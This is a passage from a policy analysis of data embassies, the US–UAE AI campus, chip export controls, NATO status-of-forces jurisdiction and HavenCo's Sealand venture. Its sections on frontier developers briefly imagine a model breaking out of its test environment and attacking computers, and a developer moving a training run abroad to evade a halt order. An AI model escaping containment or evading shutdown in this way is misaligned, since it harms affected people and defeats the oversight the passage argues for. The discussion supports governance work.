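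The Forum says the legal basis could be either a treaty, like Estonia's with Luxembourg, or a host statute, like Bahrain's. It presents Saudi Arabia's three hubs as a further development of the host statute. The Forum does not recommend one over the other, although only a statute would let the host change the terms alone. It also suggests no minimum notice period, so both Luxembourg's 24 months and Bahrain's 120 days would fit the framework.

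The Forum advises the two states to log every request by the host or a third party for access to the data, and says a joint commission could regularly review the logs and audit results. It warns that "weak observability can defeat strong paper protections". A guest state cannot tell whether the host is keeping its promises if it cannot see who is using its machines.

The framework would also let guests encrypt their data end to end, with no intermediary holding a key. Data is harder to keep encrypted while it is being processed, so for that stage the Forum recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates the data so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. The guest must still trust the company that designed the hardware.

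Another suggestion, particularly relevant to AI, is that the parties could agree on time-limited protections so that a surge in demand within the host country does not deprive the guest of computing. Without them, a host could keep every promise about the guest's data while giving most of the chips to its own companies.

### The Blair Institute's four tiers

The Tony Blair Institute sorts these arrangements by what the guest state wants from them:

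| Tier | What the guest state gains | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preservation | A backup from which it can recover data and systems | Damaged data, loss of access, weak legal protection |
| 2. Technical continuity | The ability to run essential systems from abroad | A failed switchover, incompatible systems, broken connections |
| 3. Operational continuity | The ability to serve citizens when its own administration cannot work normally | Unclear legal authority, loss of access, public distrust |
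| 4. Capability | Cloud services, computing power or AI that it cannot provide at home | Dependence on a provider, export controls, difficulty in switching supplier |

Estonia began with tier 1 and is now preparing for tiers 2 and 3. G42's offer belongs mainly in tier 4. The Institute considers tier 1 fairly well established and the others less tested.

The Institute says that in tier 4, legal guarantees from the host state may not be enough on their own. It names four risks they may not cover: access to the provider, embargoes, the allocation of computing power and the governance of the platform. The provider's home government might order it to suspend a ministry's account. A third country might ban the sale of replacement chips. In a shortage, the provider might give computing power to a customer who paid more. It might also change its terms of use so that a model no longer did what the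 ministry needed. A promise of inviolability would not help in any of these cases, because none of them involves the host's police entering the building.

Nighat, who works at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, thinks this problem goes back to the original data embassy, because Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia helped Estonia with the technology. In Nighat's view, a data embassy gives a government the appearance of sovereignty while private companies control the machines. The criticism is stronger against rented AI computing than against Estonia. Estonia owns its equipment in Luxembourg, and that equipment would keep running for some time if a supplier withdrew, whereas a ministry that rents chips by the hour could lose access to them at once.

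The Institute recommends that governments use several providers, build systems that can move between them, keep encryption keys and access rules under national control, and trace their dependence on subcontractors and software updates. This advice is sensible, but it works less well for AI than for ordinary government software because spare clusters are hard to find. If all the providers are American, a single US government order could affect all of them.

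A host can also apply pressure without openly breaking its agreement. In a trade dispute, for example, the Institute says the host could use tariffs, regulatory delays or compliance checks to affect the guest's costs or access. The guest would struggle to prove that a slow inspection of its cooling system, for instance, was politically motivated.

The Institute predicts that digital embassies will become "an essential strategic tool", although it accepts that nobody yet knows how many governments would use them for critical systems, or whether their demand would pay for large AI sites. These uncertainties weaken the case for tier 4, which needs the most investment and with which there is the least experience, although the Institute maintains that they do not weaken the overall case. Its recommendation that governments start small and test each arrangement under stress is easier to defend.

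### Commercial interests behind the framework

Several contributors to the Forum's paper work for organisations that could profit from digital embassies. They include people from G42, AWS, the software company Palantir, the AI cloud company CoreWeave and the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala. Others are officials from India's investment promotion agency and the Forum's affiliated centre in Saudi Arabia, which represent countries that want to host digital embassies. Some contributors, including several academics and the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, had no obvious stake.

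These interests do not make the advice wrong. The framework calls for systems that customers can move elsewhere and warns against relying on one provider, though a large cloud company has little commercial reason to encourage either. The contributors' interests may have affected the choice of problems more than the advice itself. The paper explains in detail how to reassure a customer but contains little about duties that would mainly burden operators, such as opening a training run to inspectors. The Blair Institute's paper lists no contributors or funders, so readers cannot check it for similar interests.

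### Missing rules for a private frontier developer

Both papers are mostly about a government that rents computing for its own work, such as a tax office that uses a language model to answer letters. In that case the government is the customer and also makes the law that applies, and it has good reason to supervise its own system. The Forum mentions that a guest could also be an organisation but does not work out what would change.

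A private company training a frontier model may rush to finish before its rivals, and an accident might harm people in countries that had no part in the agreement. Some protections that suit a government tenant would make such a company harder to supervise. Strong encryption would keep out safety inspectors as well as spies. A tested plan for moving to another site would help a tenant leave an unreliable host, but it would also help a developer escape an order to stop.

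One gap is the inspection of training runs. The Forum calls for independent audits and for AI safety evaluations that match the sensitivity of the workload, but both papers seem to base sensitivity mainly on how confidential the data is. A developer could train a dangerous model on public web pages, and such a scheme might give the run its lowest sensitivity rating. An agreement for frontier AI would have to base inspections on the model's likely abilities or the amount of computing used. It would also have to name the inspectors and let them test saved versions of the model during training, which they could do on the developer's own machines without taking a copy of the weights.

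Incident reporting needs similar changes. The Forum wants operators to prepare for failures of energy, networks, cybersecurity and supply chains, which are mostly threats to the site. A frontier developer might also have to report the theft of model weights, or a model that had broken out of its test environment and attacked other computers. The agreement should define such incidents and require the developer to report them to both governments by a deadline set in hours or days. If the developer told only the guest state's regulator, the host might learn too late of a danger on its own territory.

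Neither paper identifies anyone who could order a training run to halt. The Institute wants governments to decide in advance who may activate backup systems in a crisis, but that power is meant to keep services running. For a frontier model, the guest and the host would have to agree whether either could order a halt alone, what evidence it would need, and how long the halt could last before an independent body reviewed it. They would also have to decide who paid for the idle chips if the alarm was false. The order would have to cover every site the developer used, because the developer could otherwise copy its saved progress to another country and continue training there.

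The last gap is liability to third states. The Institute recommends that agreements define liability and a way to settle disputes, but it focuses on the guest and the host. As under Estonia's treaty, a third country that suffered an attack launched from the site could not use the agreement's dispute procedure, and the guest and the host might each refer it to the other. The two governments could prevent some of this by agreeing in advance which of them would receive such claims and by requiring the developer to carry enough insurance to pay them.

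## The US–UAE AI campus in Abu Dhabi

G42, the company behind the "Digital Embassies" offer, is also building the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, where a private developer could run frontier models abroad. The campus has a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI is to be its first large tenant. The two countries' presidents unveiled the project on 15 May 2025, and it was the largest of its kind outside the United States, according to the official announcement.

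The campus appears to have no embassy-like status. The US Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), promises no immunity for the buildings or machines and no exemption from UAE law. The American export rule of July 2026, which sets out who may receive AI chips in the UAE, promises neither. The UAE Embassy's web page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists the arrangements protecting American technology but does not include an immunity, which would be worth advertising. The two governments could have a confidential agreement, but on the public record the campus is UAE territory under ordinary UAE law, and Washington's influence there comes from export permissions, contracts and assurances.

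In data embassy terms, the UAE is the host state and the United States is the home state of the American operators. There is no guest state because the UAE has not agreed to recognise another country's law on the site.

### What exists in December 2026

The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the cluster's first 200 megawatts were complete. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE's capacity and 4% of the planned campus's. The site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and machines, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. It has therefore probably not begun regular work for customers. The UAE Embassy's page gives a figure of 500 megawatts for 2026, which looks optimistic.

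American chips reached the UAE before the buildings were ready. In November 2025 Washington cleared G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class systems, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. A preliminary agreement would allow about 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that the first batch had arrived but did not say where it would go. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had said in January that the first deliveries would supply the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate.

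The remaining four gigawatts may be spread across several sites instead of the single ten-square-mile campus originally planned. After Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres in March 2026, officials began to consider a network of sites across the UAE, some of them underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. The first phase is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and in April Iran's armed forces named it as a possible target.

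G42 leads the project and is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. Microsoft, the American investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala hold stakes in it. OpenAI is to be the main tenant of Stargate UAE and one of its operators, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025). At the launch, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said American companies would run the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services from them.

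According to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, American customers will use and resell computing power from a G42 facility. G42 obtained the clearance for the first chips, so it probably owns them as well as the building. If so, an American operator's control would rest mostly on its contract and software.

### Chip licences and audits

The United States can regulate the chips after they leave its territory. Its export rules cover the first sale abroad, any later shipment to a third country, and transfers within a foreign country. If G42 sold a rack of servers to another company in Abu Dhabi, the sale could need American permission even though the rack never left the city.

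The Commerce Department approved Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain on the condition that both meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has asked the department to publish these requirements. G42 has its own controls for American chips, called the Regulated Technology Environment, and audits are meant to check that they work. An audit can reveal that a chip is missing or that an unapproved customer has used one. But an auditor has no power over the site beyond what G42 has agreed to, and unless the department publishes its requirements, outsiders cannot judge how much an auditor may see.

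If G42 broke a condition, Washington could refuse the next shipment, prosecute people within its reach and penalise American firms that had helped. It could not send agents to collect the chips without the UAE's consent. It also has few enforcement staff. Around the time of the May 2025 deals, CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* described the responsible agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped. The bureau does keep an export control officer in the UAE.

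### The 2024 assurance agreement and chip tracking

Washington had reason to want assurances from G42 because of the company's links to Chinese companies. G42 once held shares in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, which created TikTok. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that China's military later used to extend the range of its missiles. The foundation's writer was on a trip sponsored by the UAE's embassy, so the writer was unlikely to be hostile to the project.

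In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its operations and moved work to Microsoft's cloud. The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the UAE Embassy says sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. TNW reports that Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology.

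Despite the agreement's name, it is unclear whether the two governments are parties to it. The embassy describes a document that Microsoft and G42 developed "in close consultation with both governments", while TNW reports that Microsoft described a binding agreement with the governments. If it binds only the companies, Washington would have to rely on Microsoft to enforce it, though it could press Microsoft hard to do so. The agreement also arose from Microsoft's investment, a year before the campus was announced, and the embassy's description does not extend it to OpenAI or Oracle.

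G42 later agreed to let American officials watch its clusters. It is piloting the Common Operating Picture, a system that uses cryptography to track every workload on G42's American AI chips and check in real time that only authorised users have access. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, praised the system at a congressional hearing in February 2026 and called it "a voluntary framework".

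If it works as described, the system could alert Washington to a forbidden customer within minutes, whereas an audit might find them months later. It would not let Washington disconnect that customer. Because the system is voluntary, G42 could switch it off without breaking a treaty, although doing so would put its chip supply at risk. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a New Lines Institute report by guest contributor Hannan Hussain, proposes writing chip trackers into the two countries' rules, which would partly fix this weakness.

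The tracking also affects G42's other business, because a foreign ministry that rented G42's American chips under a digital embassy agreement would want to keep its work private from other governments. The agreement would need to specify what the Americans could see of the ministry's programs through the Common Operating Picture, and whether the ministry could object.

### What changed in July 2026

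On 10 July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category with the most favourable treatment, which also includes NATO countries. According to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026), the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries coordinate their controls on sensitive goods.

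The new status did not free all AI chips from licensing, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out in response to press reports. The rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips and then exempts a list of recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
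- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other companies can ask to be added, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. Separate restrictions still apply to everyone, including limits on training AI models for Chinese companies when the exporter knows the models are intended for military intelligence or weapons.

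The rule considerably loosened Washington's control over the most important companies at the campus. Before July, they needed a licence for such chips, and the Commerce Department could use each application to demand information or impose conditions. It cannot do this when chips ship without a licence. The rule does not mention the conditions on chips that G42 had already received under licence, so those conditions may still apply.

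Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that it is unclear what the United States got in return for this relaxation. The official statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support in the war against Iran and its commitment to prevent misuse of American technology. It adds that the UAE "reaffirmed" its promise to match its AI investment at home with investment in American data centres. The UAE had already made that promise in 2025, so it is not much of a new concession, which supports the critics. The military help was real, but it doesn't show that the chips are secure.

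Washington kept a deadline for G42 and Core42, which must apply again to keep their exemption if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 declined to comment, and no decision had been made public.

American ownership would bring less security than TNW suggests. TNW argues that it would turn a licence into a property right, the only solution that needs no renewal. But an American G42 would still depend on a rule that Washington can amend, and it would have to obey American law in many other respects. Ownership would give the US government more control than tracking would, because the government could give orders directly to G42's parent company.

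Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the licence requirement partly relies on the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide set of chip controls from the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it, but never formally repealed it. If the Commerce Department completed the repeal without replacing the text that the requirement relies on, it could remove its own control over the most advanced chips going to unlisted companies in the UAE.

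### What the UAE keeps

None of these instruments transfers authority over the site. The UAE keeps control of the land, police and courts, and its ruling family has a strong say over the buildings through G42. In Luxembourg, the landlord is also a state company, but a treaty limits what the state may do. At the campus, the UAE's national security adviser controls the landlord, and no published treaty limits what he may do in either role.

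Electricity is probably the UAE's most effective source of leverage. According to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the campus at full capacity could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand. In a shortage, the government would have to choose between the campus and other users.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies "disclose data or alter operations", and that even a close ally's laws and intelligence services may not serve American interests. Forced disclosure is a familiar risk at other data centres, but an order to alter operations is more particular to AI computing, since a government may care more about who gets to use the chips than about what is on them.

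### A conflict over priority

Suppose an American company operates the first 200 megawatts of the campus and rents the machines from G42. A regional war disrupts shipping, and the UAE orders the operator to give a state-owned ports company priority use of half the chips to run an AI model that reroutes cargo. The US government forbids the operator to comply, because the change would displace an American customer working on a military contract.

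Such an order is plausible, since the United States has a similar power under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move its orders to the front of a company's queue. The UAE could justify its order because the campus is on its territory, while Washington could base its ban on the operator's nationality. Both governments also expect Emirati organisations to use the campus. The May 2025 announcement reserved the computing for large American cloud companies and approved providers, but those companies can sell to local customers.

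The US government would first have to find a rule that forbids the change. State-owned companies are not on the July list, so if renting chips makes the ports company an "end user", the operator needs a licence. If renting does not make it one, the Commerce Department would have to impose a new restriction. For the Ministry of Defence, which is on the list, the export rule would not forbid the change, so a new restriction would again be necessary.

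The operator would probably obey Washington, because its executives, most of its money and its future chip supply are within American reach. The outcome would then depend on how quickly each side could act. The times here are rough estimates for a case in which the operator can manage the cluster from the United States.

| Measure | Who can take it | Time to take effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
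| Block the ports company's access to the cluster | The operator, on Washington's order | Minutes to hours | G42 technicians may have physical access to the machines |
| Cut the electricity | The UAE | Minutes to hours | The ports company gets no computing either |
| Enter the site and question local managers | UAE police | Hours | The managers may not have the passwords |
| Reinstall the machines for the ports company | The UAE, through G42 | Days to weeks | It needs skilled staff and a suitable AI model |
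| Stop new chip deliveries | The US Commerce Department | Days | The chips on site keep working |
| Fine or prosecute those who disobey | Either state | Months to years | Each can reach only people and assets within its power |

The American ban would hold for the first few hours, because the operator could refuse to run the ports company's model. The UAE could respond by shutting the cluster down, but that would hurt the customer it was trying to help. If the war lasted several weeks, G42 could probably wipe some machines and run them without the operator. It might not obtain the operator's model, since good encryption would protect the weights, but the ports company could use a model with public weights.

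Washington's export powers would matter more over the following years. The Commerce Department put the July rule into effect the day it announced it, without a public comment period, and could legally tighten the rules just as fast. If it did, chips already in Abu Dhabi would still run, but G42 would not get the next generation, and spare parts could become scarce. A government planning a five-gigawatt campus would have to weigh that loss against a few weeks of better shipping.

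In a cluster that G42 ran itself, however, the company would almost certainly follow the UAE's order, and there would be no American operator to refuse it. If the tracking system covered that cluster, American officials might see the ports company's work begin. They could then threaten G42's chip supply, but they could not stop the work that day.

### Dependence on both sides

Brookings warns that a host can gain leverage over American technology and economic decisions because moving a large cluster is expensive and slow. The paper compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but calls the comparison imperfect and doubts that AI sites will become as concentrated. It also says the United States might have to make new security commitments to defend such sites.

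Two hundred megawatts would give the UAE little leverage of this kind, because an American company could replace that capacity elsewhere. The risk grows with the campus and depends on what the companies run there. The announcement emphasised services for customers within 3,200 kilometres, which suggests that much of the work will be inference. Losing an inference site would slow answers for its users until other sites took over. If a developer trained its next model there, a shutdown could set back the company's whole programme. Inference also carries a risk of theft, because a server needs a copy of a model's weights to run it.

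The paper lists these dangers but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later studies. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google is one of the companies on the July list. If anything, that might have encouraged a more favourable view of overseas sites than the paper takes. It reaches the moderate conclusion that the United States should decide which work may go to which country and under what conditions.

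Both governments say the present arrangement works. The July rule calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and says its authorities cooperate closely with American officials. Otaiba said of his country's choice of American technology, "We are not hedging." The embassy also notes that GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker with UAE backing, has made classified microchips for the US military for 15 years, and that the two countries signed a nuclear energy agreement in 2009.

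This record gives some reason to trust G42. The company gave up Huawei's equipment at a commercial cost, and a company planning to pass chips to China would have little reason to volunteer for constant tracking. However, the evidence comes mainly from the two governments, which both want the project to succeed, and the campus has hardly been used. At the February hearing, Democrats also asked whether the chip approvals were connected to an earlier deal in which a firm tied to Sheikh Tahnoun bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Helberg rejected the suggestion, and TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct.

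The official case is also mostly about China. Licences, audits and tracking are ways to learn whether chips or computing power have gone to the wrong user. Even if they worked perfectly, they would not resolve the priority dispute, because the ports company is not a Chinese front and the UAE would give its order openly. They also would not settle which government's instructions an operator should follow if one of them wanted a dangerous training run stopped.

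### What embassy status would add

A treaty could make the United States a guest state at the campus. Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg protects only equipment and data that belong to a state, but under this treaty the UAE would have to protect private companies too, as Saudi Arabia's draft law might do in an extended hub. If the campus became a network of sites, the treaty would also have to name each one.

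In the priority dispute, such a treaty would keep UAE police out of the building and prevent G42's technicians from taking over the machines on the government's behalf. A ban on requisition, like the one in Estonia's treaty, might also cover an order to hand over computing time, though the drafters should make this explicit. The operator would get a notice period before having to leave, and Washington could take a dispute to arbitrators. The UAE could still cut the electricity unless the treaty guaranteed a supply.

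The UAE would lose the power to direct computing on its own soil in an emergency, and its police would need permission to investigate a crime inside the campus. The arrangement would also undermine G42's plan to host other governments' systems under their own laws, because a ministry from a third country could not have the exclusive protection of its own law if American law governed the whole campus. To allow for G42's plan, the treaty would have to exclude some buildings, where the US government would have the least control.

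The United States would lose some of its freedom to change policy. The permissions it grants now can be withdrawn quickly, and G42's expires in April 2027. The UAE would be unlikely to offer lasting immunity in exchange for a temporary exemption, and would probably ask for a guaranteed supply of chips. A guarantee strong enough to satisfy Abu Dhabi would weaken Washington's main threat if something goes wrong. A site with formal American status might also increase pressure on the United States to defend it.

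American operators would benefit most, because they would gain protection from the local police while both governments would give up powers. This may be why the present arrangement suits the governments better than a company that receives conflicting orders.

The two governments could settle the priority question with a much narrower agreement. It could reserve a fixed share of the chips for UAE customers, define the emergencies in which that share may rise, and require compensation for anyone who loses computing time. A separate clause could let American inspectors visit the site. The UAE has already accepted something similar at a facility in Abu Dhabi, where US customs officers enforce American law and inspect travellers before they fly. The UAE gave the officers specific powers for this work without making the facility an embassy.

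## Enclaves that cover land and people: foreign military bases and HavenCo

US customs officers in Abu Dhabi have a few powers for one task. Foreign military bases need broader rules because their soldiers live in the host state, drive on local roads and sometimes commit crimes. Data embassy agreements protect machines and records but contain little about how people behave, so the rules for bases are a better guide to dividing authority over what people do at an AI site.

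### Which state tries a visiting soldier

NATO's members signed an agreement on visiting forces in London on 19 June 1951, and the Government of Canada's *Status of Forces Agreement* (1953) reproduces the text. The agreement calls the host the "receiving State" and the guest the "sending State". Visiting forces must respect the host's law, and Article VII determines which state may punish them for an offence.

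If an American airman stationed in Italy breaks only one country's law, only that country may punish the offence. Sleeping on guard duty, for example, might break only American law, so only the United States could punish it. The same rule covers offences against a state's security, such as spying or leaking official secrets.

Most serious crimes, such as murder and theft, break both states' laws. One state then has the "primary right" to prosecute. The guest has this right if the offence is solely against its own property or security, or against another member of its force or a dependent. The guest also has it if the offence arose from something the accused did, or failed to do, on official duty. The host has it in every other case. The United States would have priority if the airman robbed another airman, and Italy would have it if the airman robbed a shop in town while off duty.

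A state that decides not to use its primary right must notify the other as soon as practicable. The other state may also ask it to waive the right. If the requesting state considers the waiver particularly important, the state holding the right must give the request "sympathetic consideration", but it does not have to agree. After one state has acquitted or convicted someone, the other may not try that person again for the same offence in the same territory, although the guest's military may still punish a breach of discipline.

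Article VII does not specify who decides whether the accused was on duty. When the same question arises in a claim for damages, Article VIII has an arbitrator decide it, who must be a current or former senior judge from the host state. For other disputes, the governments must negotiate and, if that fails, go to NATO's council. They have no independent tribunal like the one in Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg.

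The 1951 agreement also lacks the entry ban found in Estonia's treaty, though agreements on individual bases may add one. It lets the guest's military police keep order on the base. The two states must help each other investigate offences and collect evidence, including by seizing objects and, where appropriate, handing them over.

### The Cavalese cable car

On 3 February 1998 a US Marine jet on a low-level training flight cut the cable of a ski lift at Cavalese, in the Italian Alps. The cabin fell more than 90 metres, killing twenty people from six countries.

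*The Incident at Cavalese and Strategic Compensation* (2000), an article in the American Journal of International Law, describes the legal dispute that followed. An Italian prosecutor sought to try the four crew members and three of their superiors for manslaughter. Manslaughter is a crime in both countries, so the case depended on which country had the primary right to try them. Italy asked the United States to waive that right. According to an inquiry by the Italian Chamber of Deputies, General Clark, who commanded US forces in Europe, refused and confirmed that the flight had been an American mission, not a NATO one. In July 1998 a judge in Trento found that the alleged offences arose from official duty and dismissed the case.

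A board of seven American officers and one Italian had already found that the crew flew too fast and well below 1,000 feet, and that their superiors had not told them about the area's 2,000-foot minimum altitude. In March 1999 an American military jury acquitted the pilot, Captain Richard Ashby, of manslaughter, largely because the military's maps did not show the ski lift. Ashby later received a six-month sentence for helping to destroy videotaped evidence.

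The acquittal caused outrage in Italy, where an under-secretary of defence asked parliament to reconsider the rules that had given the United States priority. The US Congress rejected a proposal to pay each victim's family up to $2 million. The families could still seek compensation under Article VIII, which requires the host to settle such claims under its own law and the guest to repay 75% if it alone was responsible. Italy's parliament later approved about $1.9 million for each victim, and the United States repaid its share.

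The agreement did prevent a struggle over who would hold the trial, and it let the families claim compensation without suing in America. It was less clear about who could prosecute the superiors. The American board recommended only disciplinary action for them, and the article cites an argument that Italy could therefore still have prosecuted them.

The article also argues that the rules relied on a Cold War assumption that people in host countries saw foreign forces as protecting them. Once that belief weakened, Italians found it harder to accept that an American jury should decide the case. A host's public would have even less reason to accept such an arrangement for a private AI company, which does not defend the country.

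### The same division at an AI site

An agreement on an AI site could divide authority in a similar way, but over inspections, accidents and security breaches instead of offences. The table shows one possible division for a private developer's cluster where the host state recognises the guest state's law.

| Event | Which state acts first | What the other state receives |
|---|---|---|
| An inspection under a training rule that only the guest has | Guest alone | Notice if the site may have to close |
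| An inspection under the host's fire or water rules | Host alone | Notice, and the right to escort the inspectors |
| An inspection of a training run that both states regulate | Guest | The results, and a place on the inspection team if it asks |
| An employee steals model weights but harms nobody outside the site | Guest | A prompt report, so that host police can look for the thief |
| A model attacks computers in the host state | Host | A place in the investigation |

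The last row departs from Article VII, whose official-duty rule would give the guest priority whenever an accident arose from the site's normal work. That work would be training and running models, so the guest would lead the response to almost every serious accident, as the United States did after Cavalese. Giving priority to the state where the harm occurs would be easier to defend to the people affected.

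Some events would fit more than one row. For example, a thief might steal the weights and then use the model to break into a local hospital. Article VII gives the guest priority to prosecute offences against its property only if they are "solely" against that property. If an AI agreement used the same word, the host would have priority in this case because its hospital was also harmed.

This division would not work if the guest suspected the host of stealing the weights. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services and insiders among the possible thieves, and warns that covert access could also let someone manipulate an AI system. The two states would therefore need to name an outside investigator in advance.

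Evidence from an AI site is also harder to share safely. Article VII lets a state hand over an object on condition that the other state returns it, which works for a damaged aircraft part. But a government that received a disk of model weights could copy them before returning it, so the host's investigators should examine the model at the site.

Article VII mainly covers who prosecutes after an offence, and the Trento judge ruled five months after the crash. A dangerous training run might require a decision within hours, so the two states would need a separate rule on who may order a halt.

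Inspectors would have to check during the training run that a developer was following the approved plan, because approval in advance would not ensure compliance. The Italian air force had approved the route over Cavalese, but the crew still flew below the minimum height.

An AI agreement would also have to define whom it covers. The NATO agreement covers civilians who work for the armed services and accompany a force, but a private company's engineers would not qualify. It also does not let the guest's military try the host's own nationals or residents, unless they belong to the guest's force. If an AI agreement kept that rule, a technician hired locally and a colleague sent from abroad could face different authorities for the same mistake.

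Article VIII's compensation rule would be worth copying because the hospital could claim from its own government instead of suing a foreign developer. The guest state would probably want the developer to reimburse it for its 75% share, since that share was meant to cover harm done by a state's own forces. The rule covers only damage in the host's territory, so victims in other countries would need another way to claim compensation.

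### HavenCo's attempt to do without a host

HavenCo was a data-hosting company that tried to operate beyond the reach of any established state. It launched in 2000 on Sealand, a platform in the North Sea about seven miles off the English coast. Grimmelmann (2012) tells its history in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, drawing on British government files, company documents and its founders' later accounts.

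Britain built the platform as an anti-aircraft fort during the Second World War. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand, which no state recognises. In 1968 an English court acquitted Bates of firearms charges because the platform was outside British territorial waters. Sealand's supporters often cite the case, but the judge found only that Parliament had not applied the firearms law there, and accepted that Parliament could apply British law to British subjects anywhere. In 1987 the United Kingdom extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which put Sealand inside them.

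HavenCo's founders included two American programmers, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, who opposed government control of the internet. They wanted to host gambling sites, pornography and company records that no foreign court could obtain, but they banned spam, hacking and child pornography. In their business plan, they predicted that annual revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year.

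HavenCo attracted only about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. It had advertised fast connections, but its fibre-optic link to England was late, and the provider later went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage. The satellite link it used instead was about as fast as a good home connection at the time. Attacks that flooded the network with traffic could take the site offline for days.

Moving their data to HavenCo also did not put customers beyond the law. If a company did business in a country, a court there could order it to produce records it controlled on Sealand and punish it for refusing. A gambling firm that wanted to take payments in a country had to set up a company there, and then usually rented servers there too. HavenCo's service cost about ten times as much as similar hosting on land. Lackey later concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support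 from banks, etc."

Sealand's rulers were a further problem. In 2002 they turned away a customer who wanted to stream films, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against them. That November they agreed to take over HavenCo and restructure its debts. According to Lackey, they broke the agreement within days, seized computers he had left behind and never paid the $220,000 they owed him. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this account and says he also put a lot of time into the company for almost no return.

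Lackey thought about suing, but a foreign court would probably have ruled that Sealand was not sovereign, and HavenCo's whole business depended on the claim that it was.

Earlier scholars attributed HavenCo's failure mainly to governments' power over the banks and internet providers it needed. Grimmelmann accepts this but argues that the company failed "not from too much law but from too little". HavenCo rejected other countries' internet laws, yet relied on international law to protect Sealand from Britain and on Sealand's law to protect the company from Sealand. No independent court or other institution was ready to enforce either protection. HavenCo also depended on British security. Sealand's security chief said in 2001 that Britain would not let a foreign power take over the platform, and when the platform caught fire in 2006, a British helicopter and firefighting tug came to help.

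One failed start-up is limited evidence. HavenCo was badly organised and launched just before many internet companies collapsed, so it might have failed in London as well. Lackey, who had lost money, is also the source of much of the inside story. But the evidence that the company needed banks, network links and British tolerance does not depend on his account.

Training a frontier AI model on such a platform would require fewer outside customers than running a gambling site and could tolerate a slower connection, so a rich developer might survive some of HavenCo's commercial problems. But training would need far more electricity and a supply of advanced chips, which governments can restrict. Courts could still give orders to any executives or investors who lived on land.

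### What the host's agreement adds

Unlike HavenCo, Estonia has a promise from a recognised state to protect its servers and to accept arbitration. Estonia also does not have to deny that other countries' laws are valid in order to enforce its rights.

Even with an agreement, there is a risk that the host government will act against the foreign party. Saudi Arabia's draft hub law would let the cabinet cancel a hub on national security grounds. Grimmelmann argues that a business has a safe base only where domestic institutions, such as professional courts and an independent press, can restrain the government. A developer choosing a host should therefore consider how the country's courts have treated foreign companies in disputes with the government, as well as the immunities it offers. The courts' record is especially important to a private company, which may be unable to start arbitration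 under a treaty between two states.

### The immunity the Philippines refused

A guest can get embassy-like immunity only if the host agrees to it. In 2026 the Philippines rejected an American request for such immunity at a planned industrial zone on Luzon, the country's main island.

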